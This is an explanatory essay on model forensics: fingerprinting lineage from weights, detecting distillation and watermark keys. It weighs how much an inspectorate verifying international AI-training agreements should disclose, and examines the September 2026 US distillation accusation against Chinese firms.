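# Publishing or withholding the methods used to detect undeclared AI training

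## What model forensics is and why its methods might be kept secret

Model forensics is the examination of a finished AI model for evidence of where it came from and how its developer trained it. Its best-known uses so far have been in disputes between developers over whether one group's model is a disguised copy of another's. If states ever agree to declare or limit the training of powerful models, an inspectorate could also use it to check the models they release for signs of undeclared training. The inspectorate would have to decide how much to reveal about its methods. An accused state will want to repeat the test rather than trust the result, but a description detailed enough for an honest expert to repeat the test would also help cheats learn what they need to evade.

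### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine what it computes. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them using billions or trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models.

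Many developers start from an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller amount of new material, for example to make it better at medicine or programming. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the new model keeps most of what was in the old one. A model's lineage is the descent of its weights from another model's. Nobody routinely checks lineage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing ancestry, reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that more than 60 percent of the site's models name no parent.

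Distillation is a different way of using an existing model. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the existing one, the teacher, without copying any weights. The student can come to behave much like the teacher, and the developer may need only to query the teacher and save its answers.

Researchers trace either kind of debt with fingerprints, which are compact measurements of a model that stay similar in models derived from it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term "model fingerprinting" to any method of verifying a model's identity or provenance. As its title suggests, the field developed around intellectual property. An examiner can compute some fingerprints directly from the weights. Others require running the model on a fixed set of test inputs, called the probe set, and recording either its internal activity or only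 its answers. *Stemma* (2026) presents a method that uses only answers, which suits models whose weights the examiner cannot access.

Comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity score. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how high it can go by chance, so the examiner also measures a reference set of models known to be unrelated and picks a threshold above which the method reports a match.

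### What a finding can claim

The most mature claim in model forensics is that two models share a lineage. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared the version of Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-2 that has 7 billion parameters, or weights, with three documented descendants and with seven models of the same design that other groups had trained independently. On the paper's scale, related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. Two descendants scored above 0.99. The third, Code Llama, scored 0.336 after a great deal of further training, but all seven unrelated models scored below 0.001. Thakur and Khoury also trained much smaller language models themselves, and their method separated all 21 related pairs of these from all 24 unrelated pairs.

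Other methods perform about as well using different techniques. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded how models respond internally to 60 pairs of probe prompts. They report scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families, on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Code Llama, the hard case for Thakur and Khoury, scored 0.989 with this method. Bin Adil and Aamir tried their tool on 15 public models whose publishers had documented the parentage. Of the 120 comparisons with candidate parents, 13 were true matches. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 and reported no false matches.

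These results are strong, but the samples are small, which limits what an inspectorate could attest to. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score in the reference set. If that set holds *n* models, and they are a fair sample of unrelated models, the chance that one more unrelated model would score higher than all of them is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With seven reference models, that is one in eight. The real risk of a false match is probably far lower, given the wide gap between the scores, but the statistics guarantee only that it is no more than one in eight. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take 999 independently trained models of the same design, surely more than exist for any large model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes most methods in the field for using rule-of-thumb thresholds without rigorous guarantees,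 which limits how far anyone can rely on them when the stakes are high.

Showing that two models are related does not establish which one came from the other. Thakur and Khoury's method gives the same score whichever model is treated as the parent, so an examiner needs other evidence, such as release records, to say which came first. The method also requires the weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width. Some earlier work recovers family trees that show which models came from which, but it does so from whole collections of models, not from a single pair.

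Claims about distillation are much less well established. A student trained from fresh weights inherits no structure from its teacher. In tests by Thakur and Khoury, distilled students scored an average of 0.002 when compared with their teachers, about the same as unrelated models, which scored 0.003. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". An examiner who suspects distillation has to compare how the models behave, but two models can behave alike for innocent reasons, because developers train on much of the same public text.

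Research on detecting distillation is recent. Shi, Zheng and colleagues proposed it as a task in its own right in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (October 2025). Their method needs the student's weights and the ability to query the teacher, and they tested it on systems that classify or generate images, not on language models. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) does concern language models, but it is about identifying which texts a developer used for distillation, and its experiments use only models that the researchers had distilled themselves. An inspectorate would want to know whether a given language model learned from another model's output, which is the subject of *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (July 2026). Other researchers have had little time to check the results, let alone to convince a hostile government that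 a method is reliable.

An inspectorate might also want to claim that a state trained a model for longer, or with more computing power, than it declared. Proposed limits on AI training often take the form of a cap on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. **Nobody appears to have published a method that estimates this number from finished weights alone.** The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

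where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The factor of 6 stands for the operations that each parameter costs per token: roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. An examiner can count N in the file. D is the trouble, because the file holds no record of it. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Train it on 4 trillion and the figure doubles, while the file stays exactly the same size.

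Researchers who want to compare training runs therefore get D, the number of training tokens, from the developers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, estimates other groups' training from public reports and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models). For the Qwen3.5 models, it had to assume the 36 trillion tokens reported for their predecessor, Qwen3. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, also uses model cards, documentation and papers. That is reasonable for research, but an inspectorate that did the same would be checking a state's declaration against information supplied by that state. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) comes closest to progress, but it concerns N, the model's size. It derives a lower bound on N from a model's outputs,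 for cases where the developer keeps the size secret, and leaves D unknown.

Forensics can still expose undeclared training indirectly. If a released model descends from one that appears in no declaration, somebody carried out a training run without declaring it. The finding would not show how much computation the run took, but it would rest on lineage, for which the evidence is best.

### Forensics among the proposed ways of verifying an agreement

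The main proposals for verifying an AI agreement hardly cover any of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at a catalog, lists ten methods, but examining the weights of a released model is not among them. A state can use five of the ten without the other side's permission: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the other side's consent. The remaining two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, need rules for the hardware.

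In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe verification that starts with states declaring where their AI chips are and what the chips are being used for. Inspectors check these declarations by visiting data centers, counting chips, installing cameras and, in more ambitious versions, re-running part of the declared work. Visits could begin immediately if states allowed them, but most of the other approaches need years of research first.

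In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that verifiers must establish both that a state's declared uses of computing power are what it says they are and that there are no large undeclared uses. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to work largely independently of the others: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. The six layers again do not include forensic study of finished weights.

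Model forensics would fit best into the search for undeclared training. Inspectors can examine an open-weight model without entering the country or a data center, so forensics is somewhat like the methods that Wasil and colleagues say a state can use on its own. But it works only on models that a state releases or fails to keep to itself, so inspectors can't examine one that never leaves a secret server.

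Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence is hard for third parties to verify. A forensic fingerprint comparison is easier to verify because it is a calculation on files. In principle, anyone with the same files can repeat it, but only if the inspectorate discloses its method.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force limits AI training or obliges states to declare it. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After a further meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).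 Neither step limits training or provides for inspections. Singapore has proposed a UN convention, which Garekar describes in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). The United States planned to press the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). A treaty-backed inspectorate is therefore still hypothetical, though an intelligence service could examine a rival's open-weight models today.

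### What to show, and to whom

In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. On one measurement of the weights, its correlation with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while unrelated models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and the analysis soon disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers, and people argued for days over the 0.927 figure before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models.

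Now suppose the parties are states. Under some future agreement, each state must declare its large training runs, and one state has an inspectorate that examines the models the others release. A rival state publishes an open-weight model, B, and declares that it trained B from scratch in a registered run. The inspectorate has also obtained the weights of another model, A, which appears in none of the rival's declarations. The similarity between the fingerprints of A and B is far above the threshold. The inspectorate concludes that B descends from A, and therefore that the rival carried out a training run it never declared, but the rival denies it.

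The rival can deny the finding in several ways. It can call the method unsound, or say that the inspectorate chose the reference set and threshold to get the answer it wanted. It can accept the match but say that perhaps an outsider produced A by downloading and fine-tuning B, which is open to all. A symmetric score cannot rule this out, so the inspectorate would have to prove that it held A before B was released. The rival can also say that both models might descend from a third, public model. That would make the declaration about B false, but would not by itself reveal a large secret run. The rival will certainly ask where A came from, and the inspectorate may have reasons not to answer.

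Whatever the inspectorate shows in reply, it has several audiences to think about:

- **Its own government** must decide whether to act on the finding. It can see secret material, but it needs to know how likely the finding is to be wrong.
- **Neutral states** may have to decide whether to back sanctions or a formal complaint. They have no access to either side's secrets and no particular reason to believe the accuser.
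- **The accused state** has experts who can test the method, and it holds the training records that could settle the matter. It also has an interest in finding fault.
- **Evaders** are any states or companies that want to hide training of their own. One who knows some or all of the forensic method is an informed evader, and can test a model against it before release.

The accused state may well be an evader too. If so, the people the inspectorate most needs to convince could also learn the most from a full explanation of the detection methods.

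The inspectorate has four broad options. It can publish the method and keep only the probe set secret. It can disclose the method in stages once it has secured the evidence in the current case, releasing parts at set times or to successively wider groups. It can put the method in escrow, depositing it with a third party under agreed rules so that experts from other states can inspect it in private. Or it can keep the method secret and ask to be believed, as intelligence services do to protect their "sources and methods", meaning how they obtained their information.

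## Separating the parts of a forensic method

The first of these options already divides a method in two, because the inspectorate would publish everything except the probe set. A method can be divided further than that. It can have up to eight parts, and an inspectorate can disclose each of them separately. Each one lets a rival check something different:

- The principle is the idea behind the method, for example that fine-tuning leaves certain patterns in the weights almost unchanged. A rival's experts can judge whether the idea is sound and try it on models of their own.
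- The code is the program that calculates the score. A rival who has the code and both models can repeat the calculation and look for mistakes.
- The settings are the choices that the code leaves open, such as which layers to measure. With these, a rival can get exactly the same score, and can see whether slightly different choices would have changed the answer.
- The reference set shows what unrelated models score. A rival can check that those models really are unrelated, and that the inspectorate did not leave out any with awkwardly high scores.
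- The threshold turns a score into a verdict. A rival can check how far above it the suspect model scored, and whether the inspectorate chose it before or after seeing that score.
- The error rates are how often the method reports a match between unrelated models and how often it misses a real one. A rival can compare them with the results of its own trials.
- The probe set is the test inputs. A rival who has them can repeat the measurement and check that nobody picked the inputs to produce a match.
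- The secret key, in methods that use one, is a random number that determines a hidden pattern. A rival who has the key can check that the suspect model really shows that pattern.

Many methods have no probe set or key. Researchers often publish the other parts at different times. Thakur and Khoury, for example, have published the principle, main settings and results of their method, but promise to release the code only after a publisher accepts the paper.

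*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) releases the code of a lineage method called GhostSpec and lists its settings in an appendix. When the program compares models with different numbers of layers, it lines up their layers and adds a penalty for each one it skips. The paper sets this penalty at 0.002. In a trial on seven pairs of models, the average scores of related and unrelated pairs differed by 0.92 at that setting, but by 0.81 when the penalty was raised to 0.01. A rival who had the code but guessed the penalty wrong could get different scores from the same two files, and might accuse the inspectorate of making up its result.

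Published code would have helped in the argument over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Wang and colleagues also examined that model and found that it most resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Anyone who doubts their figures can run their program, which nobody could do with the anonymous analysis.

### A method with no secret inputs

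The method of Thakur and Khoury, which they call centered residual signatures, uses only the weights of the two models. A language model processes text in a series of blocks. Each block receives a list of *d* numbers (4,096 of them in the version of LLaMA-2 that they tested), calculates a correction, and passes on the sum of the list and the correction. To calculate the correction, the block multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, W_in, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_out. The method ignores the nonlinear function and multiplies the two matrices together:

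M = W_out × W_in

This is the branch product. It has *d* rows and *d* columns, which both refer to the same *d* positions in the list. It can be split into two parts:

M = (tr(M) / d) × I + R

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. R is what remains after subtracting the identity part.

Training builds up the identity part in every model of this type, so it is not evidence of ancestry. Thakur and Khoury did slightly worse than guessing when they tried to identify related models from that part alone. The method therefore discards the identity part and keeps R, which differs between independently trained models but largely survives fine-tuning. In a test on small language models, this step reduced the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

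For each block, the examiner writes out R as one long list and scales it to length 1. The result, φ, is the block's signature. To compare models A and B, the examiner pairs up their blocks in the way that gives the highest total similarity, then averages over the L pairs:

S(A, B) = (1 / L) × Σ (φ_A · φ_B)

The dot means multiplying two signatures number by number and adding the results. This gives 1 if the signatures are identical and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The average, S, is the lineage score.

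The calculation uses no prompts and involves no randomness, so anyone who has both files and follows the same steps should get the same score. It also takes little compute. Comparing two models of about 30 million parameters took five milliseconds on one graphics processor.

The settings still matter because the examiner has to multiply the right matrices, which depend on the model's design. Some image-recognition networks have three matrices in each block. In a preliminary test, Thakur and Khoury checked whether branch products could show which layers belonged to the same block. They got 91 to 100 percent right when they multiplied all three matrices, but did no better than chance when they left out the middle one. A rival who knew only the principle could easily make that mistake and honestly report that the method doesn't work.

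An inspectorate could publish every part of this method and still be able to run the test. But it may want to keep secret that it has the file for model A, which a rival would also need to repeat the comparison.

### How many unrelated models are enough

The threshold, τ, is the highest score between A and any of the *n* reference models, U₁ to Uₙ:

τ = max S(A, Uⱼ)

The p-value, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability that B would rank this high if it were unrelated to A:

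p = (1 + number of reference models scoring at least as high as B) / (n + 1)

Suppose that B is unrelated. If it is also no different in kind from the *n* unrelated reference models, each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so B will come top by chance once in *n* + 1 times. This is why the p-value for LLaMA-2 could not be lower than one in eight, or 0.125. An inspectorate would need 19 reference models to claim a p-value of 5 percent, and 99 to claim 1 percent.

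To work out the probability of guilt, a government would have to consider both the p-value and how likely the violation seemed before the test. A p-value of 0.125 therefore doesn't mean that the accused has a 12.5 percent chance of being innocent.

The formula also doesn't account for how far ahead B is. Code Llama scored 840 times as high as the best-scoring unrelated model, but it gets the same p-value as a model that only just came top. An inspectorate could make a much stronger claim by assuming that the scores of unrelated models follow a particular distribution, but the rival could dispute that assumption, and seven scores are too few to establish whether it holds.

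Adding fine-tuned versions of models already in the reference set provides little new information, because versions of the same parent inherit most of its weights and so tend to get similar scores. A hundred versions of one unrelated model are barely more useful than the model itself. Thakur and Khoury apply this rule to one of their own tests on small networks. The test has 84 unrelated pairs, but the pairs involve only three original models, so they treat the sample size as three, which gives a p-value of 1/4. Counting every pair would give 1/85, or about 1.2 percent.

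A rival would probably attack the reference set first, since it could do so without disputing the mathematics. The seven models in the LLaMA-2 test include two versions of OpenLLaMA and two of Baichuan. The rival could argue that two models from the same team are not independent, because the team may have reused its data and training methods. Counting each team's models as one would leave five groups and a p-value of 1/6.

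It could also say that the reference models are the wrong kind. They come from unconnected groups, whereas A and B supposedly come from the same country and perhaps the same laboratory. Separate training runs in one laboratory might produce models that are more alike than models from unconnected groups. Thakur and Khoury have some evidence against this. They trained eight small language models on the same collection of stories from different random starting points, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.004 in the tests they report. But the inspectorate would need to show the same for large models, and nobody is likely to train dozens of those just to provide a reference set.

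An inspectorate also cannot borrow a threshold from another type of model. The highest score between unrelated models was 0.20 in one set of small networks, 0.004 in the small language models and 0.0004 in the LLaMA-2 test. According to the paper's text, all seven unrelated scores in that last test were within 0.00005 of zero, but its results table gives 0.0004 for the first version of OpenLLaMA. Since the highest unrelated score sets the threshold, the table's figure makes it eight times higher. All three descendants score far above either figure, so the finding stands. A hostile government would still exploit the discrepancy, and the inspectorate could answer quickly only by releasing the code and the original scores.

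### Thresholds chosen after seeing the scores

Thakur and Khoury's rule at least leaves the examiner no choice of threshold once the reference set is fixed. Other researchers choose their thresholds by looking at the results. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) measures the distance between two models' weights, so a low number indicates a relationship. The researchers compared two well-known models with their descendants and with ten unrelated models. They set the threshold at 24 after finding that all the descendants were at distances below 21 and all the unrelated models were above 34. In a later comparison, a descendant from which developers had removed many weights had a distance of 23.25. The method counted it as related, but would have missed it if the threshold had been 22.

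Choosing a threshold this way is normal in research, where the aim is to show that a method can separate two groups. In an accusation, the rival can say that the inspectorate adjusted the threshold until it implicated the suspect. The best answer is to fix the threshold using one set of models and test it on another.

Wang and colleagues chose GhostSpec's thresholds to best balance false matches against missed ones on 55 pairs of models. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 12 new pairs, some much smaller and some much larger than the originals. Both versions of the GhostSpec score classified all 12 correctly, though on one version an unrelated pair scored 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61.

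### A method with a private probe set

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, present a method called TrFP that also needs access to the inside of the model, but measures the model while it is running. The examiner gives it a prompt and records its internal state, which is a list of numbers, before the first layer and after each layer. Call these states h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. For each layer *l*, the examiner calculates three quantities:

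ρ_l = |h_(l+1) − h_l| / |h_l|

δ_l = ρ_l − ρ_(l−1)

e_l = |h_(l+1) − h₀|

The vertical bars stand for the length of a list, treated as an arrow in space. ρ is how much the layer changes the state relative to the state's size, δ is how ρ differs from its value at the previous layer (set to zero for the first layer), and e is how far the state has moved from where it started. Because all three are based on lengths, the examiner can compare models whose internal states have different numbers of entries.

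The examiner then subtracts the average over all the prompts at each layer. This removes what the model does with any text and leaves the differences in how it handles particular prompts. Finally, the examiner puts the three quantities on a common scale to produce the fingerprint. For a model with 32 layers and a probe set of 200 prompts, it has 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers. To compare two models, the examiner matches layers at the same relative depth, measures how similar the three numbers are for each prompt, and averages the results. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

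In the main test, TrFP classified 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs without error. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248. But all the pairs came from only seven model families, so the problem with counting relatives applies here too. Each model can be compared with only six unrelated families, so the ranking formula can't give a p-value below 1/7. Three of the seven families also come from one developer, Alibaba.

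Tang and colleagues took their threshold of 0.5 from earlier work, rather than deriving it from a reference set, so that they could compare their method with others on equal terms. The choice of threshold can determine whether a method looks good or useless. In Tang and colleagues' tests, REEF, an earlier method that also compares internal states, gave unrelated pairs an average score of 0.728 and related pairs 0.889. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly reported a match for every unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues had set REEF's threshold at 0.83, which lies between the two averages. A rival could quote whichever threshold suited it, so publishing a threshold is of limited use without the reasons for choosing it.

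Only the set of probe prompts has to stay secret in TrFP. Tang and colleagues assume that an evader knows the whole procedure apart from the prompts, and they tested the method against such an evader. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The probe set can be small, because although scores fluctuated with 10 or 20 prompts, those from 100 to 200 prompts were close to those from 1,000.

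Keeping the prompts secret makes the error rates harder to check. Tang and colleagues tried prompts from five public collections, on subjects such as privacy, bias and factual accuracy. The related model scored well above the unrelated ones every time, but the scores varied between collections. Error rates measured with published prompts may therefore not hold exactly for the secret ones. The inspectorate would have to measure them again with its own prompts, and the rival would have to trust the result.

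The rival would also have reason to suspect the prompts. Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can make two unrelated models look related under HuRef, an earlier fingerprint that depends on test inputs, by choosing those inputs. For this reason, they designed SELF to use only weights. Nobody appears to have shown that the same trick works on TrFP, but a state that has never seen the prompts cannot rule it out.

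### A method that depends on a secret key

Inherited weights don't help detect distillation or trace a model re-distilled to hide its origin. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a watermark, which the teacher's developer plants in advance as evidence. A language model normally chooses each token at random from the likely candidates. A watermark replaces this randomness with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens. The text looks normal to anyone without the key, but a student that trains on enough of it picks up a faint tendency toward the same pattern.

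The examiner looks for that tendency by comparing the real key with decoys, which are generated in the same way but were never used to mark text sent to the teacher's users. For each key, real or decoy, the examiner has the teacher answer a set of prompts with its output marked by that key. The examiner also collects the suspect model's answers to a separate set of prompts. For each collection of answers, the examiner then calculates how the weights of a small third model would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives one direction of change for the suspect and one for each key.

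At first these directions all look alike, because the answers are all about the same subject. The examiner therefore removes the 100 main directions of variation found in the answers of 43 public models that never learned from marked text. If the suspect trained on the teacher's output, what remains of its direction should be closer to the real key's than to those of the decoys. With *m* decoys, the p-value is:

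p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real key) / (m + 1)

This is the same formula as for centered residual signatures, except that it ranks keys instead of models. The difference matters because an examiner can generate as many decoy keys as necessary. Chang and colleagues used 999, enough for a 0.1 percent claim. Preparing each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly 450 hours for the whole set, and the examiner can reuse the set for other suspects. Training 999 unrelated language models would take far more computing time.

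Chang and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, distilled from a DeepSeek model on mathematical reasoning. With the threshold set for a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected 79 percent of the students when each marked choice depended on one preceding token, and 45 percent when it depended on three. The best previous method that needs only a model's answers detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent in the same two settings.

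A rival would notice that the guarantee on false alarms holds only on average over randomly chosen keys, whereas any given developer has one particular key. Chang and colleagues tested each of 1,000 keys on the 43 public models, at a threshold that should give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The median key's rate was 4.3 percent, but one key in ten had a rate of at least 9.9 percent, and the worst key's rate was more than 23 percent. Each key had only 129 trials, so some of that spread is luck, but the worst keys' rates were nearly twice as high as luck would explain. An inspectorate should therefore measure and report the false-alarm rate of the actual key, although the rival could not check that rate without the key.

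The rival would also want proof that the developer did not choose the key after seeing the scores. In any set of a thousand keys, one will always rank first, so a developer who could name that one as the "real" key could make any model look guilty. The developer can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the key before anyone examines the suspect model. A commitment is a code that fixes a file's content without revealing it, so any later change can be detected.

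Detection also depends on the choice of prompts. In a test with an allowed false alarm rate of 1 percent, where each marked choice depended on one preceding token, the method detected all 100 students from their answers to mathematics problems like those they had learned from. It detected 5 percent from programming questions and 1 percent from ordinary conversation, which is no better than chance. A negative result on a subject chosen by the rival would therefore not clear its model. To choose suitable prompts, the inspectorate would need a good idea of what the student had learned from the teacher.

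This method would not help with the inspectorate's case against models A and B, because the rival has no reason to watermark a secret model's output for the inspectorate. It could help if the suspected teacher belonged to a cooperative developer. The developer would have to watermark the outputs before distillation and let the examiner generate new ones under the decoy keys. Some developers have begun watermarking their outputs. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

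If the developer gave the rival the key, the rival could check the finding, but it could also recognize marked text from then on. The developer would then have to change keys, and the old key would be useful only for text that people had already collected.

The table compares the parts of the three methods.

| Part | Thakur and Khoury: centered residual signatures | Tang and colleagues: TrFP | Chang and colleagues: Watermark Basins |
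|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Related models share patterns in their branch products | Related models change their internal state in similar ways from layer to layer | Students pick up a pattern planted in the teacher's output |
| Code | Can be public | Can be public | Can be public |
| Settings | Which matrices to multiply | Which quantities to measure and how many prompts to use | Subject of the prompts, choice of measuring model, number of directions to remove |
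| Reference set | Unrelated models of the same design; seven for LLaMA-2 | Other model families; six for each model tested | Decoy keys, made to order; 999 in the tests |
| Threshold | Highest score in the reference set | Fixed at 0.5 | Rank of the real key among the decoys |
| Error rates | No errors in 45 pairs of small language models or 10 LLaMA-2 comparisons | No errors in 770 pairs, all from seven families | Missed 21 to 55 percent of students when allowing 0.1 percent false alarms; false alarms vary by key |
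| Probe set | None | **Must stay secret** | Prompts on the suspected subject; the p-value does not depend on keeping them secret |
| Secret key | None | None | **Must stay secret** while in use |

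## Finding out what a rival state needs in order to believe a result

The usual argument for publishing a forensic method, despite the risk of helping evaders, is that a rival state will believe only what it can reproduce. There is little direct evidence for this, and both "reproduce" and "believe" are vague. Reproducing a result can mean anything from reading the scores to trying the method on a hundred other models. Belief can differ within a government, or from what it says publicly, because a finding may convince its experts while its spokesperson goes on denying it.

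### Four levels of proof

In the imaginary case from earlier, an inspectorate says that the rival's model B descends from model A, which the rival never declared. The inspectorate could offer proof at four levels.

| Level of proof | What the rival receives | What it can rule out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the accuser's word | The conclusion | Nothing | Everything except who made the claim |
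| Seeing the evidence | The scores, or the records behind the charge | A charge with nothing behind it, or one that contradicts itself | Whether the evidence is genuine and complete |
| Rerunning the test | Both models, the code, the settings and any secret inputs | Invented scores and mistakes in the calculation | Whether a high score really means descent, and where A came from |
| Testing the method on models of known origin | The method, but not A | A method that finds matches between unrelated models | Whether the inspectorate applied the method properly to A and B |

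A rival state is unlikely to act on another state's word, although states sometimes do, especially when the other is an ally. Intelligence services also pass information to international inspectorates, which can then check it themselves.

Rerunning the test and testing the method check different things, so neither can replace the other. If a method always gives high scores, a rival who reruns it on models A and B will get the same high score as the inspectorate and learn nothing from it. Testing the method on other models would expose the fault, and the inspectorate would not have to hand over A.

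### The US accusation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. This is a real example of security agencies making claims about how companies in a rival state trained particular models, although the accusation did not concern undeclared training and no treaty was in place for the companies to break.

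According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens from US models over millions of exchanges, starting no later than late 2024. The agencies wrote that the extraction was "likely with Chinese government awareness" and was the core of the companies' development strategy. They said the companies got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers.

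The claims about each company are quite specific. The table's details on Z.AI come partly from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a security trade press account.

| Company | Period | US models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
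| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | A longer list, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving its models' programming, customer service and other skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and the programming tool Claude Code | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4's programming and ability to act as an agent |
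| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

A skeptical reader can check very little of this. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, dates and skills, but contain no account records, sample exchanges or measurements of the Chinese models. The agencies cite only one source in the DeepSeek entry, the company's own technical report. They use it to argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

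The agencies did describe what such campaigns look like. SecureWorld reports that the signs include groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies also say that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. These details could help a US company search its own records, which was the advisory's main purpose, but they don't help an outsider check whether the agencies identified the right culprits. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the campaigns.

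Some companies that say they were victims have given figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges, made between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. These figures come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders have to trust a competitor of the accused companies.

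Even complete records could show only that someone at DeepSeek asked Claude a great many questions, not that DeepSeek trained R1 on the answers. To show that, the agencies would need evidence from inside the company or a forensic test of the model. Anyone could repeat such a test, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 and V3, but model forensics is weakest for claims that one model was trained on another's answers.

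### Dates that do not fit

One part of the advisory is hard to reconcile with public release dates, which readers can check. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve US models came out after that, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February.

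Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August, an experimental version of V3.2 in September, and V3.2 itself in December. If the agencies meant to include all of these, DeepSeek could have used each model on the list for at least one of them.

The stated period is still wrong, or at least too short. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, which is already late for "mid-2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so DeepSeek could have used it for the final V3.2, but hardly by the middle of the year.

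The most likely explanation is careless drafting. Perhaps someone combined the models from a longer campaign with the dates of a shorter one. The main accusation could still be true, and a dated record of the queries could clear up the mistake. Without that record, a hostile government can point to an allegation that is impossible as written, and neutral governments can't tell whether the accusation has more serious errors.

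### China's reply

In *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law. The rest of its statement is mostly about whether the companies had done anything wrong. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, and that US companies' own research reports show they have distilled Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of double standards and of using its security agencies to protect the commercial interests of a few firms. It also objected to the regional restrictions in some US companies' terms of use.

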